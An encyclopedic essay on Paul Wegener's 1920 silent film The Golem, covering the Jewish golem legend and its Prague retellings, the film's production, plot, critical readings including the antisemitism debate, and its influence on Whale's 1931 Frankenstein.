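# Wegener's 1920 Film The Golem: How He Came into the World and the Servant That Runs Amok

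## The golem legend and the film Wegener made from it in Berlin

*The Golem: How He Came into the World* (*Der Golem, wie er in die Welt kam*) is a German silent film of 1920. Paul Wegener and Carl Boese directed it in Berlin, and Wegener played the golem, a huge clay man. A rabbi in old Prague brings the golem to life to save the city's Jews from expulsion, but the golem later turns violent. The film was Wegener's third about the golem and is the only one that survives complete. Lüdicke (2016), in *Horror and Magic*, credits him with shaping the popular image of the golem more than anyone else, including its clumsy walk and odd haircut. Writers on computers later used "golem" as a name for a machine that its makers may fail to control.

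In Jewish tradition, a golem is an artificial human that a learned man makes from earth and brings to life with holy letters or names. It usually cannot speak. The legend is far older than the film, but the parts most people know, such as the Prague setting and the rampage, are late additions.

### From a psalm to a household servant

The word *golem* appears once in the Hebrew Bible, in Psalm 139, where the speaker tells God, "Your eyes saw my unformed limbs" (in the translation printed in Sefaria's *The Golem*). The rabbis of the Talmud, the ancient collection of Jewish law and lore, applied the word to Adam. In their account of his first day, God gathers the dust in the first hour. In the second hour Adam is a golem, a body without a soul, and he receives his soul in the fourth.

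Another passage of the Talmud tells of an artificial man without using the word "golem". Rava, a famous Babylonian rabbi, created a man and sent him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. Zeira spoke to the man and got no answer, so he concluded that a fellow scholar had made him and told him to return to his dust. The story is only twenty-three words long in the original Aramaic, according to *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* in The New Atlantis, and it doesn't explain why Rava made the man or why Zeira destroyed him. Schäfer, in *The Golem in Berlin*, takes the man's silence as proof that he lacked the breath of life, which only God can give.

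In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, circles of pious Jews in the Rhineland turned these hints into a ritual. Their handbook was the *Sefer Yetzirah* ("Book of Creation"), an obscure older text in which God builds the world out of ten numbers and the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet. Eleazar of Worms, who died in 1238, left instructions for the ritual. The student purifies himself, puts on white clothes and never works alone. He kneads unploughed mountain soil with fresh water into a body, then recites combinations of letters over it, limb by limb. Reciting them in reverse order undoes the work. In some stories, the Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", is written on the golem's forehead, and rubbing out its first letter leaves *met*, "dead".

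Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism who wrote the main part of the Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, describes the ritual of making a golem as an ecstatic experience with a symbolic meaning, and finds no practical use for a golem in any of the early texts. These texts warn of dangers other than a golem breaking things. Abraham Abulafia, a thirteenth-century mystic, warned that mispronouncing a letter could displace a limb in the reciter's body. In one medieval tale, the prophet Jeremiah and his son make a man who erases the letter from his forehead and explains that people will now worship his makers in place of God.

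That fear arrived once storytellers made the golem a servant. Scholem places the first legends of a golem servant among German Jews of the fifteenth century. Later ones gathered around Elijah of Chelm, a Polish rabbi who died in 1583. The Christian poet Christoph Arnold wrote down a version, printed in 1674, that Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, regards as the template for most modern ones. The servant starts small and grows a little every day, so the household has to rub out the letter while someone can still reach it. Elijah waited too long, and when he finally tried to unmake his golem, it fell on him and crushed him. Jakob Grimm, the collector of fairy tales, retold Arnold's story in 1808, including how the master reaches the letter by ordering the golem to take off the master's boots, so that it has to bend down. The golem never disobeys him, but he has put off stopping it for so long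 that its clay crushes him when he erases the letter.

### Rabbi Loew and the forgotten Sabbath

Judah Loew ben Bezalel, the Rabbi Loew of the film, was a real scholar in Prague who died in 1609. There is no evidence that anyone in his own time connected him with a golem. Leiman, in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, finds no golem in Loew's many books, on his epitaph, or in a biography of him from 1745. Two writers from the end of the eighteenth century provide stronger evidence, because both discussed golems without crediting Loew with one. In a sermon of 1780, Yedidiah Tiah Weil, a Talmud scholar born in Prague, listed famous golems, including one by an earlier Prague rabbi and the one from Chelm, but none by Loew. A few years later, Saul Berlin mentioned a miracle that Loew performed for the emperor, and in the same passage attributed the golem to a different rabbi.

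Scholem thought the tale passed from Elijah to Loew in the second half of the eighteenth century. It may have, but on Leiman's evidence the Loew version can hardly have been common knowledge by then. The earliest version in print is from 1834, in a long footnote to *Der jüdische Gil Blas*, a comic novel by Seligmann Kohn. A blog post, *The real new earliest known source in print for the Golem* (2011), drew attention to the footnote, and Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, trace two more of the best-known Loew legends to the same novel. Kohn presents the story as local lore about the attic of Prague's Old New Synagogue, so people in the city were probably telling it before he wrote it down, though nobody knows for how long.

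Kohn's footnote already contains the Sabbath version. Loew's golem runs on a slip of paper in its mouth with God's name written on it. The rabbi uses one slip on weekdays and another on the Sabbath, and he takes the paper out at night. One Friday evening he forgets. As the congregation sings the psalm that opens the Sabbath, the golem begins to rage and the whole building sways. The worshippers stop singing, Loew puts the right paper in, the golem calms down, and the prayers go on.

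Leopold Weisel, a Bohemian doctor and folklorist, published a fuller telling in 1847. His golem chops wood, carries water and sweeps the streets all week, and Loew removes the paper before each Sabbath because a servant too must rest. One week Loew forgets, and the golem tears down houses, throws rocks and uproots trees. Jewish law forbids work on the Sabbath, whether creating or destroying, so Loew may not be allowed to stop it. But the Old New Synagogue has not yet begun its Sabbath, and the rest of the city waits on it, so he can still act. He runs out and tears the paper from the golem's mouth. The clay falls to pieces, and Loew never makes another golem.

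In both tellings, a careful man is at fault for skipping a routine once. The golem has no grievance or plan, and Weisel gives no cause for its fury except the missed rest. Weisel's version remained the standard for about sixty years, according to *A folklore legend about power and its limits*, the University of Oregon's account of Dekel and Gurley's research.

A forgery replaced it. In 1909 Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, published a set of stories about Loew and the golem that he had made up but claimed to have found in a manuscript by Loew's son-in-law. His golem protects the Jews of Prague against the blood libel, the false charge that Jews murder Christians for ritual purposes. Chajim Bloch plagiarised the book in a German version of 1917. Rosenberg's golem is a good servant. Leiman points out that it never kills anyone, and The New Atlantis finds no more than a hint of the runaway in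 either book. The golem in Wegener's 1920 film combines the two versions then in circulation, the household servant that went wild through an oversight and the reliable guardian.

### Wegener's three golem films

Wegener, a Berlin stage actor, heard the legend in Prague in 1913 while shooting *The Student of Prague*. He first filmed it in 1914, with Henrik Galeen as co-writer and co-director. *Der Golem*, which opened in Berlin in January 1915, is set in its own time. An antiques dealer finds the clay figure that a rabbi animated four centuries earlier, revives it as a servant, and loses control of it when it falls in love with his daughter and she recoils. The love story has no source in folklore; the Jewish Virtual Library lists it among modern writers' additions.

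This first film ran to 1,250 metres, or roughly an hour. Until recently archives held only two fragments of it, 20 and 77 metres long, along with the screenplay and some stills from Wegener's estate (Le Giornate del Cinema Muto, *Monster of Fate*). Then a reel of the American release turned up in a museum in Buenos Aires. The Munich Film Museum used the reel in assembling a 24-minute version (Alanen 2017, *Der Golem (1915) (2017 restoration Filmmuseum München)*).

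The second film, *The Golem and the Dancing Girl* (1917), was a comedy. Wegener plays an actor who notices how much his golem costume frightens people and wears it to a party to impress a dancer. The film is lost, though the Munich archive has published a reconstruction of about twelve minutes made from photographs.

Wegener disliked the compromises he had made in 1914 and wanted to get closer to the legend as he had heard it in Prague. So the 1920 film tells how Loew made the golem, which is why it is subtitled *How He Came into the World*.

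### Did the film come from Meyrink's novel?

Catalogues and encyclopedias often trace the film to *Der Golem*, a bestselling novel by Gustav Meyrink, an Austrian writer who had lived in Prague for years. In *Special*, a programme note for the Vienna film festival, Loacker lists the film as "based on the novel", and according to the Jewish Virtual Library, the book inspired the film. Wegener reportedly named the novel as the source of his first version.

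Wegener could have read Meyrink's novel in instalments while he was preparing his first golem film. Meyrink worked on the book from 1907, and a magazine serialised it from December 1913 to August 1914. Wegener shot the film in 1914, the censor passed it on 22 December, and it opened on 15 January 1915. The film almost certainly did not influence the novel, since the last instalment appeared months before the film opened.

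The films' plots differ from the novel's. Meyrink's central figure is a jeweller with a damaged memory, and his golem is a ghostly presence that returns to the alleys of the ghetto every thirty-three years. The Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem* calls the golem's role in the novel marginal. Neither the dealer's rediscovered statue in the 1915 film nor the rabbi's rescue plan in the 1920 film comes from Meyrink. Gelbin concludes that the novel's success at best inspired Wegener, and that the 1920 plot largely follows Bloch's supposed folktales.

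She is probably right about Meyrink, but Bloch explains less than she suggests. Bloch's book came out two years after the first film, which already had a clay servant, a life-giving amulet, an unhappy love and a string of killings. Bloch and Rosenberg also mostly leave out the golem running amok, which any listener in Prague could have picked up from the Sabbath story.

Meyrink's novel is more likely to have influenced the look of the 1920 film than its story. In the novel the houses of the ghetto are the "true masters of the street" and come alive at night, and Augustin suggests in *Bringing the Film Set To Life* that the designers may have had this in mind. By coincidence, the wise scholar in the novel has a daughter called Miriam, as Loew does in the 1920 film, while the daughter in the 1915 film is Jessica. The novel made golems fashionable and perhaps supplied an atmosphere, but the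 film is not an adaptation of it, and its story came from the legend and its retellings.

### A ghetto at Tempelhof

For the third film Wegener had a whole ghetto built at the Tempelhof studios in Berlin. He brought in a friend, the architect Hans Poelzig, who wrote to the sculptor Marlene Moeschke that he saw something "magnificent and phantasmagorical" in the project and could not do it without her. According to Augustin, Poelzig supplied the ideas for the exteriors, while Moeschke designed interiors, props and costumes and later built the set. Film credits have usually named only Poelzig.

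Their houses lean and taper, with gables that rise like flames behind a wall of sharp battlements. Moeschke repeated the flame shape indoors, in the pointed arches of the emperor's hall. One page of her sketchbook shows a Gothic arch beside a tree with thick roots and bent branches, and the finished ghetto looks as if it had grown. Augustin connects the buildings, which seem half alive, with the film's subject of bringing clay to life. Wegener said the result was "not reality, but the atmosphere in which the golem breathes."

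Lüdicke calls this the first three-dimensional set in film history that actors could enter and stand on, but *Cabiria* (1914) and *Intolerance* (1916) had already put crowds on enormous built sets. The claim makes better sense as a comparison with Robert Wiene's *The Cabinet of Dr. Caligari*, which had opened in Berlin earlier in 1920. Wiene's designers painted their crooked town on canvas, including many of the shadows and patches of light, so the actors play in front of a picture. The Tempelhof set had the distortion built into its walls, and Wegener's actors could climb its stairs and pack its lanes.

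Solid walls also let the cameraman, Karl Freund, cast real shadows where Wiene's team had painted them on. Freund would later work on Universal's horror films in Hollywood. Wegener cared a good deal about lighting. "Film's actual poet is the camera," he wrote, in a passage that Gelbin quotes, and he compared the role of light and darkness in film to their role in music. Some of that taste came from the theatre. He had trained in Max Reinhardt's company in Berlin, and Reinhardt was famous for handling crowds and for staging with light. Poelzig also had a link to Reinhardt, for whom he had just rebuilt a former circus as a playhouse.

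*The Golem* is Expressionist in its sets and lighting, but less so in its storytelling. Expressionism in German cinema means the use of distorted shapes, light and acting to convey states of mind. The Viennale's *Der Golem, wie er in die Welt kam* finds the film completely committed to the style, and Sanders, in a note for the Berkeley film archive, calls it a landmark of Expressionism. Wegener's own aim of a "kinetic poetry" that gives up the image of objective reality is close to a definition of the style. In *Caligari*, the narrator who describes the warped town turns out to be a patient in an asylum, so the viewer may take the distortion as his. In *The Golem*, no character imagines the ghetto. Its crookedness expresses the mood of the place, and the film tells the legend quite straightforwardly.

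### Release and restoration

The film opened on 29 October 1920 at the Ufa-Palast am Zoo in Berlin. The premiere sold out, and the film played to full houses for two months. Il Cinema Ritrovato's *Der Golem, wie er in die Welt kam* ranks it as the major German success of the 1920–21 season. It opened at New York's Criterion Theatre in 1921 and ran for sixteen consecutive weeks, the longest run of any film in a single theatre that year. The *New York Times* praised the acting and likened the sets to those of *Caligari*.

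Part of the enthusiasm in Germany was national. Barzilai (2020), in *The Golem, How He Came into the World*, reports that viewers and critics saw the film as a German victory in cinema after the defeat on the battlefield. Barzilai also reads the film partly through Wegener's violent and traumatic service on the Western front. The subject was topical too, because Jews were fleeing to Germany from pogroms further east. Many settled in poor districts such as Berlin's Scheunenviertel, where antisemitic mobs attacked them in 1923. German History in Documents and Images' *Paul Wegener, The Golem* suggests that audiences might have thought of such streets when they saw the ghetto on screen, which is plausible but is an inference, not something viewers reported. Gelbin finds the film ambivalent, with a Jewish sorcerer at its centre and a jeering Christian court that it plainly treats with contempt.

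For decades audiences knew the film mostly from poor copies, because all known prints went back to three incomplete sources. The Friedrich Wilhelm Murnau Foundation and the Belgian Cinematek restored it from an original negative in the Cinematek's collection. The restoration is usually dated to 2017, although the Deutsche Kinemathek's *Film Restored* gives 2018. Hans Landsberger's score for the original release, which had seemed lost, was found in 2018, and an orchestra first performed the reconstructed music in Weimar in September 2020.

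## How the clay servant is animated, commanded, lost and stopped

The film opens on a night sky, where Loew reads in the stars that a disaster threatens the Jews of Prague. He warns the elders. The emperor then signs a decree ordering the Jews to leave the ghetto by the next change of the moon. In the title cards, as translated in German History in Documents and Images, the emperor accuses them of having crucified Christ, disregarding Christian feast days, seeking other people's "wealth and blood" and being skilled in the black arts. A young knight, Florian, carries the decree to the ghetto, where he and Loew's daughter Miriam fall for each other. Loew has cast the emperor's horoscope and twice warned him of misfortune, and he uses this to ask for an audience.

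Loew is also making a golem in secret, from a drawing with instructions. freemasonry.bcy.ca's *Der Golem (1920)* transcribes a title card that credits the figure to a "Thessalonian" sorcerer of classical times, so the film gives the design a non-Jewish origin. On another card, Loew speaks of bringing the golem to life "to save my people". Fromholzer's *Paul Wegener, Der Golem, wie er in die Welt kam* (2025) quotes Wegener's 1921 book of the film, which adds a prophecy that this figure would one day rescue the Jews from great distress.

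### Forcing the word from Astaroth

To come alive, the clay needs a secret word guarded by the spirit Astaroth. According to the title cards, a magician with the right spell can force Astaroth to reveal the word, but only under favourable planets. When Venus enters Libra, Loew decides the time has come. He draws a circle around himself with his wand, the circle bursts into flame, and the assistant steps inside. Loew calls on Astaroth, and a mask with staring eyes floats out of the dark towards the camera. Smoke pours from its mouth and forms the letters AEMAET, which stay on the screen for about three seconds. The assistant collapses, lightning flashes, and Loew holds up a star to fend off the spirits. Then he writes the word on paper, puts it in the amulet and fixes the amulet to the golem's chest, and the golem wakes.

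AEMAET is a spelling of *emet*, the word on the golem's forehead in some of the old stories. Nobody in the film erases the first letter, though summaries of the film often include this detail. According to one of the title cards, the golem lives for as long as it wears the amulet, and it stops when someone takes the amulet out. The paper inside is closer to the slip in the golem's mouth in the nineteenth-century tellings.

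The golem is therefore hard to create but easy to operate. Loew needs a spellbook, the right planets and a demon to get the word, but once he has written it down, anyone, learned or not, who can reach the golem's chest can switch it on or off. The medieval ritual used the letters with which God had made the world, whereas in the film, as Fromholzer points out, nobody calls on God, and Loew boasts of having snatched the word from "the dark powers".

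### The golem at work

At first the golem does as it is told, helping around the house and fetching water. Loew then takes it to the emperor's Rose Festival, where it frightens and fascinates the court. The emperor asks for another marvel, so Loew conjures moving pictures of the Jewish patriarchs crossing the desert. He forbids the audience to laugh or speak. They keep quiet until they see Ahasuerus, the Wandering Jew of Christian legend, who must roam the earth because he taunted Jesus on the way to the cross. The courtiers laugh, Ahasuerus comes towards them, and the palace begins to fall in. The golem holds up the ceiling on Loew's order.

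The emperor withdraws the expulsion order. German History in Documents and Images attributes this to gratitude. The critic Siegfried Kracauer, in a passage that Fromholzer quotes, says the emperor agrees in panic, in exchange for Loew's help. Either way, the golem has done what Loew made it for, by brute strength and under direct orders. A ram's horn announces the news in the ghetto, and people dance in the lanes.

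### Who or what causes the killing?

Back home, the golem becomes disobedient and threatening. Loew manages to remove the amulet, and the golem turns back into clay. He then reads a warning about creatures brought to life by magic: when Uranus reaches a certain position, "Astaroth will reclaim his instrument", and the clay will turn on its master, bent on deceit and destruction. But the community is celebrating, and Loew goes down to join in, leaving the golem intact.

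During the synagogue service, the assistant, who is also in love with Miriam, finds her with Florian. He puts the amulet back and sends the golem after his rival. It chases Florian up to the roof and throws him off.

The disaster has three possible causes: the golem's own disobedience, Astaroth and the assistant. The first two may well be a single cause, since the warning about Astaroth explains the disobedience Loew has just seen. Loew has already dealt with that danger by removing the amulet, without which the golem can do nothing, as the ending confirms. If the assistant had left the golem alone, it would have remained a harmless statue regardless of where Uranus moved. The assistant's restart is therefore the decisive cause, though Astaroth is still needed to explain why a servant that held up a ceiling on command now does so much damage that nobody asked for.

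Wegener's Loew remembers to take the paper out, which Loew forgets to do in the Sabbath story, but disaster follows because somebody else can put it back. Loew is still partly to blame, because he had read the warning and yet left both the figure and the written word within reach of a man who had watched the whole animation. Nothing in the plot suggests that he passed the warning on.

Critics disagree about what the assistant tells the golem to do to the knight Florian, which determines whether the golem disobeys when it kills him. In *Containing the Monster*, Spiro (2013) writes that the assistant orders the golem to kill Florian. In *Narratives of transgression, from Jewish folktales to German cinema*, Gelbin writes that he tells it to seize the intruder, but in a later essay, *Golem and Mirjam*, she writes that he calls on it to destroy Florian. In another common version, he only wants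 Florian out of the house.

The assistant's reaction favours the milder versions of the order. He is horrified when Florian falls and runs away, which would be odd if he had just asked for a death. The golem probably took the order too far. The assistant wants his rival gone, and the golem kills him, an instance of what the mathematician Norbert Wiener later called literal-mindedness. If Spiro's account of the order is right, the golem simply obeyed. Either way, the killing doesn't show the golem acting on its own plan, and the better evidence for that comes after this scene.

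### The fire and the child at the gate

The golem sets the house on fire and drags the unconscious Miriam through the ghetto by her hair. The assistant runs to the synagogue for help, and the crowd begs Loew to save them again. Loew casts a spell, apparently to drive Astaroth out of the golem. The golem leaves Miriam lying on a stone, goes to the ghetto gate and breaks it open.

Outside, in the sunlight, a mother and child are bringing flowers to a statue of the Virgin Mary, and some little girls are playing. The girls run away from the golem, except for a blonde child who offers it an apple. It picks her up and smiles. In Wegener's book, this is the first time it has smiled, and the child pats its clay head as if it were a toy. Curious about the star-shaped amulet, she pulls it out, and the golem collapses. This happens about nine and a half minutes of screen time after Florian's death.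 The Jews find the golem at the gate and carry it back into the ghetto, and the film closes on a Star of David.

The child doesn't know what the amulet does, so she stops the golem by accident, though Loew's spell may be the reason it is gentle enough to pick her up. Their meeting is the only time in the film that anyone approaches the golem without wanting a service from it. Schönemann, a writer on Wegener whom Fromholzer quotes, sees the open gate, the light and the apple as images of a free life that needs no purpose. That reading fits the golem's smile better than its situation, because its free life ends as soon as a child tugs at the amulet.

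### Resentment, war and forbidden love

Kracauer's reading is the most famous, but writers often apply it to the wrong film. According to Gelbin, Kracauer thought the resentful golem reflected Germans' resentment of their isolation after the First World War and anticipated the Nazi dictatorship. But in *From Caligari to Hitler* (1947), Kracauer bases his argument about resentment on Wegener's first golem film, released in 1915, and on *Homunculus*, a 1916 serial about a man grown in a laboratory. He took his account of the first golem film from its co-writer, Henrik Galeen.

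Kracauer argues that both creatures discover that they are different from everyone else and that nobody can love them. Their loneliness turns to rage, and they destroy whatever is in their way. He compares them with the German middle class, which had never made a successful revolution and, in his view, suffered from feelings of inferiority and isolation. The remark about Hitler applies only to Homunculus, who makes himself dictator of a large country, stirs up riots so that he can crush them, and finally starts a world war.

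Little of this carries over to the 1920 film. The women at court shrink from the golem, which leaves a trace of the rejected suitor. But the golem turns violent when a jealous man restarts it and directs it at someone, without first recognizing its own loneliness. In his passage about the palace, Kracauer instead describes the 1920 golem as obeying like a robot, with brute force serving as reason's tool to free the oppressed. This description fits the first half of the plot well.

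Barzilai links Wegener's film to the First World War, and her book *Golem: Modern Wars and Their Monsters* (2016) treats the golem as a figure of modern warfare. According to *The Mutable Monster*, Cohen's review of the book, Barzilai thinks the film not only re-creates shell shock but also brings out the golem's humanity, and so the possibility of giving life new meaning "after the mass carnage of the war".

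Wegener served in the trenches of Flanders until July 1915, and his war diary, which Fromholzer quotes, often mentions clay. He writes of clay-caked coats and of lying under something heavy, reaching for it and grasping soft clay. Spiro adds that the golem's stiff walk may have reminded audiences of men who came home from the war with injuries or artificial limbs.

The war reading is plausible as an account of what audiences saw in 1920, but it doesn't explain where the golem's walk came from. Wegener had already played a clay golem in the film he shot in 1914, and that film's screenplay has it move slowly, "like a ponderous machine", so the walk came before the wounded veterans. The war reading is stronger on the plot, in which a weapon made for defence wrecks the community it was meant to defend. It is strongest on the ending, when the golem walks out of a burning town into the sun and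 smiles at a child. It is weakest on what happens in between, since Florian dies because of a love affair.

That step is central to Gelbin's reading. She sees the golem and Miriam as the rabbi's two rebellious children, because the creature he makes breaks the bounds of nature and his daughter crosses the line between Jew and Christian. The golem kills the Christian lover and drags Miriam off, and afterwards the assistant promises to forgive her and keep her secret. For Gelbin, the golem serves to restore the patriarchal order and the line between the two religions. Her reading fits the sequence of events closely, because the assistant restarts the golem for exactly that reason and gains from it.

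Gelbin also finds a violent desire for Miriam in the golem, but this claim is weaker. In Wegener's book, the golem drags Miriam behind it carelessly, "like a child its doll", which sounds more like indifference than lust. The golem's love for the dealer's daughter drove the plot of the 1915 film, and critics may be reading some of it into the later one. Spiro does so openly when she attributes the rampage to a golem overcome with desire, although she describes the assistant's order a few pages later.

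Gelbin also reads the film as being about art. Loew resembles a film director because he makes moving pictures and a moving man, and both creations collapse. In her view, the golem stands for the independence of anything an artist makes, and the film is a warning against putting such things to idle uses. The palace scene supports her, since the courtiers treat Loew's pictures as trivial entertainment and nearly die as a result. But the golem saves them in that scene, and the assistant later uses it out of spite rather than idly.

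### The argument over antisemitism

Critics have disagreed for decades about whether the film is antisemitic. Gelbin contrasts Paul Cooke, who considers it an example of antisemitism in the cinema, with Dietmar Pertsch, who finds that it largely avoids the antisemitic imagery then common on European stages and screens.

The plot offers one of the better arguments for Cooke's side. The emperor's decree accuses the Jews of black magic, and the film next shows a rabbi practising it. At least on Kracauer's account of the palace scene, the rabbi then frightens the Christian emperor into changing his mind. Spiro adds evidence from the staging. The Jews of the ghetto appear as a mass, whereas the courtiers are individuals in bright light. The crooked, hunchbacked houses seem to share the character of the people who live in them. Miriam is the dark seductress of an old stereotype, and her Christian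 lover has an affair with her and dies because of it. In 1918, two years before the premiere, Artur Dinter published *The Sin Against the Blood*, a bestselling novel that warned Germans against mixing the races.

The film's defenders argue that Loew is a dignified figure, with none of the caricature that Gelbin sees in the vampire's hooked nose in *Nosferatu* (1922). Money, the staple of antisemitic propaganda, hardly matters in the film. The arrogant Florian does pay a bribe, but the Jewish gatekeeper who takes it is bent and starving. The magic is less damning than it looks, because Jewish folktales also treat the golem as a work of magic, and Loew's scenes with his assistant recall Goethe's *Faust*, the most respected work in German literature. The crowds have good reason to be agitated, since they are about to lose their homes. The palace falls on people who laugh at Jewish suffering,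 and even Spiro calls that scene Wegener's most powerful condemnation of European hostility to the Jews.

The ending is harder to interpret. Spiro argues that "Christian salvation," in the form of a blond child, destroys the golem and that the Jews play no part in it. She is right about the imagery. The child stands in sunlight outside the walls, in clear contrast to the dark ghetto, near a statue of the Virgin, whose name is a form of Miriam's. But in the plot the Jews are not helpless. Loew has already removed the amulet once, and he casts his spell before the golem's mood changes. Spiro also claims that Loew gives the golem life to serve himself and not to save the Jews, but his words on the title card contradict this.

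Some early Jewish audiences seem not to have objected to the film. According to Fromholzer, Jewish periodicals in New York advertised it alongside golem plays and musicals. The American release also added a prologue about the expulsion of the Jews from Nuremberg in the fifteenth century, Cohen reports. This made the golem even more plainly part of a story about persecution.

Gelbin takes a middle position. She credits Wegener with undoing the stereotype of Jewish money and making Loew an artist, but finds that the film falls back on clichés about crowds and women and that its message is ultimately conservative. This seems about right. The evidence for sympathy is mostly in the characters' actions and the evidence for prejudice mostly in their appearance, so critics who concentrate on one or the other will disagree.

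Gelbin also traces a later echo in *Jud Süß*, Veit Harlan's Nazi propaganda film of 1940. Wegener's film ends with a Star of David, and Harlan's begins with one, as if it were the sequel. Both films show a Rabbi Loew gazing at the stars, and Harlan shot key scenes in Prague's Old New Synagogue to make his slanders look authentic. Gelbin infers the link from these resemblances, but older Germans in the audience could well have recognised them. She thinks it unfair to blame Wegener for what Harlan did with his material. Harlan's changes support her view, because he turned the stately rabbi of 1920 into a corrupt and physically deformed man.

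## What the 1931 Frankenstein took from the film

Universal Pictures released *Frankenstein*, by the English director James Whale, in November 1931, eleven years after *The Golem* opened in Berlin. The scientist Henry Frankenstein stitches a man together from corpses and brings him to life in a thunderstorm, with the help of a hunchback, Fritz. Boris Karloff plays the monster as a huge, slow creature that cannot speak. Many writers on horror films think the monster was modeled on Wegener's golem. Marilyn Ferdinand states this as fact in Keyframe's *The First Monster Masterpiece*, and the reviewer for 366 Weird Movies is sure that Karloff studied Wegener's performance, but neither gives a source.

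Hollywood knew the film. It first screened there in the autumn of 1921, according to Fenyvesi's *Images of the Secret Self*. Marzola's *German Cinema Comes to Hollywood* reports that the next year a satirical columnist in *American Cinematographer* admitted the film was great art but disliked its exaggerated sets and tinting.

### Did Whale watch *The Golem*?

The most specific claim comes from Felicia Feaster, who wrote in a 2003 article for the film channel TCM that Whale screened *Caligari*, *The Golem* and Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) to refresh his memory of German Expressionism. The claim is believable, but Feaster cites no source, and no interview or biography has surfaced to confirm it. If the story has a first-hand origin, it is most likely to be found in James Curtis's biography of Whale, because, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998), Curtis met the director's longtime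 companion, David Lewis. Another writer, for Keyframe, says that Whale "reportedly" ran *Caligari* over and over, but doesn't mention *The Golem*.

A better-documented link to *The Golem* is Robert Florey, the writer-director whom Whale replaced. Taves (1987), in *Universal's Tradition of Horror*, draws on Florey's recollections and his surviving shooting script, which has his handwritten changes. Universal approached Florey in March 1931. He wrote a five- or six-page outline in under a week, then a full script with Garrett Fort, who mainly supplied the dialogue. Taves says Florey took elements from *The Golem*, other German films and the Grand Guignol, a Paris theatre known for its gore, but doesn't say which came from *The Golem*. The only film named in the script passage Taves quotes is *Metropolis*, whose laboratory Florey wanted to evoke.

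Florey shot a test of about twenty minutes, which turned out so well that Whale demanded the project. Universal moved Florey to *Murders in the Rue Morgue* and took his name off the American credits of *Frankenstein*. Whale dropped most of the camera movements Florey had planned, but he made few changes to the story and kept most of the Expressionist sets that Florey had sketched with the art director Charles D. Hall. Florey had imagined the laboratory in an old tower with a spiral staircase. Lee Price's *The Golem Revisited* (21 Essays, 2011) suggests that the winding stairs in Loew's house set the pattern for many later staircases in horror films. *The Golem* could therefore have influenced the finished film through Florey, even if Whale never saw it.

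Bela Lugosi, the star of *Dracula*, played the monster in Florey's test, and according to legend he was made up to look like the golem. Forshaw says that the make-up "apparently" owed something to Wegener. And You Call Yourself a Scientist!'s *Frankenstein (1931)* (2016) repeats the story of an ungainly headpiece but cautions that no footage of the test has been found. Janne Wass, who wrote Scifist's *Frankenstein*, withdrew an earlier claim that photographs exist. Florey and his cameraman, Paul Ivano, both remembered Lugosi looking almost exactly as Karloff did later. Both men were at the test, though Florey had reason to stress his own contribution to the famous monster. Even if the legend is true, the studio abandoned that make-up.

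### A heavy body that cannot speak

Jack Pierce, Universal's make-up artist, designed Karloff's face and said he had spent three months studying anatomy, surgery and burial customs. Pierce reasoned that Frankenstein, who was not a doctor, would replace a brain in the simplest way, by cutting the skull open like a lid and clamping it shut. That gave the monster its flat head and metal clamps. Karloff suggested the putty on the eyelids. Pierce's reasoning started from a body made of corpses and did not depend on the clay figure in The Golem.

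The monster's silence is also weak evidence of borrowing from *The Golem*. Karloff's monster is mute, as the golem of Jewish tradition usually is, while the creature in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel speaks eloquently and quotes *Paradise Lost*. But Scifist points out that the monster had been mute on stage since 1823, when Richard Brinsley Peake's *Presumption; or, the Fate of Frankenstein* opened in London. Peake also invented the assistant, Fritz. In 1826 Henry Milner's *The Man and the Monster* showed the creature rising slowly and rigidly from under a cloth as it awoke. Fenyvesi compares the creation scenes in the two films because both put the maker, the assistant and the creature in one frame, but Whale could have found all three in the theatre.

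The monster's walk is harder to explain without Wegener's influence, although the stage monster had already become slower. T. P. Cooke, who played the monster in 1823, was agile and lightly dressed. Hamilton Deane, who played it in Peggy Webling's 1927 play, the official source of Whale's film, wore a large, heavy overcoat. Wass infers from the coat that Deane's performance was more static and lumbering, but considers his monster still very different from Karloff's. Wegener was about six feet six and wore weighted platform shoes. Karloff was of average height, so the studio gave him thick-soled boots, and steel struts to stiffen his legs. The boots weighed thirty pounds according to TCM, but about eleven pounds (five kilograms) according to Scifist.

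Price traces the boots from *The Golem* to *Sunrise* (1927), which the German director F. W. Murnau made in Hollywood. Murnau put his leading man in weighted boots so that he would lumber menacingly towards his on-screen wife. The route is plausible, but Price infers it from the resemblance. EBSCO credits the monster's staggering gait to Pierce, and other characters in German films also moved unnaturally, including the vampire in *Nosferatu* and Cesare, the sleepwalker who kills on his master's orders in *Caligari*. Cesare may also have inspired another scene. He enters the heroine's bedroom and carries her off, and Karloff's monster gets into the room of Henry's fiancée, Elizabeth, on her wedding day. But Shelley's creature had already killed Frankenstein's bride on her wedding night. The golem is bulky as well as stiff, unlike Cesare, a slender man in black, so the monster's body and walk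 are the best physical evidence for Wegener's influence.

### The girl at the gate and the girl at the lake

In both films, the creature also meets a small girl who isn't afraid of it. Price knows of no earlier image of a huge, manlike monster with a little child, and the pairing soon became a regular feature of the *Frankenstein* sequels.

In Whale's film, the escaped monster comes across Maria playing by a lake while her father is away. She asks him to join her and gives him flowers. They throw the flowers into the water, and he is delighted to see them float like boats. When he runs out, he throws Maria in as well. She sinks, and he flees in distress. Her father carries her body into town through the crowds celebrating Henry's wedding, who form a mob, hunt the monster to a windmill and set the building on fire.

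The girl at the ghetto gate hands the golem an apple, much as Maria hands the monster a flower, and each creature responds with pleasure. In both films an innocent mistake then decides what happens. In *The Golem*, the girl makes it when she pulls out the amulet, which ends the danger from a creature that has already killed Florian and set fire to the ghetto. In *Frankenstein*, the monster makes it when he drowns Maria, not understanding that a child will not float. Until then he has killed only Fritz, who tormented him, and Dr Waldman, Henry's old professor, who was about to dissect him. Maria's death turns the whole town against him.

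For decades, most audiences saw a lake scene that ended much closer to Wegener's image. Several American states censored the drowning in 1931, and Universal later cut it from the negative, so the scene broke off before the monster threw Maria in. The missing shots returned in the 1980s. According to 366 Weird Movies, the cut led some viewers to imagine something worse than what Whale filmed, that the monster had molested her.

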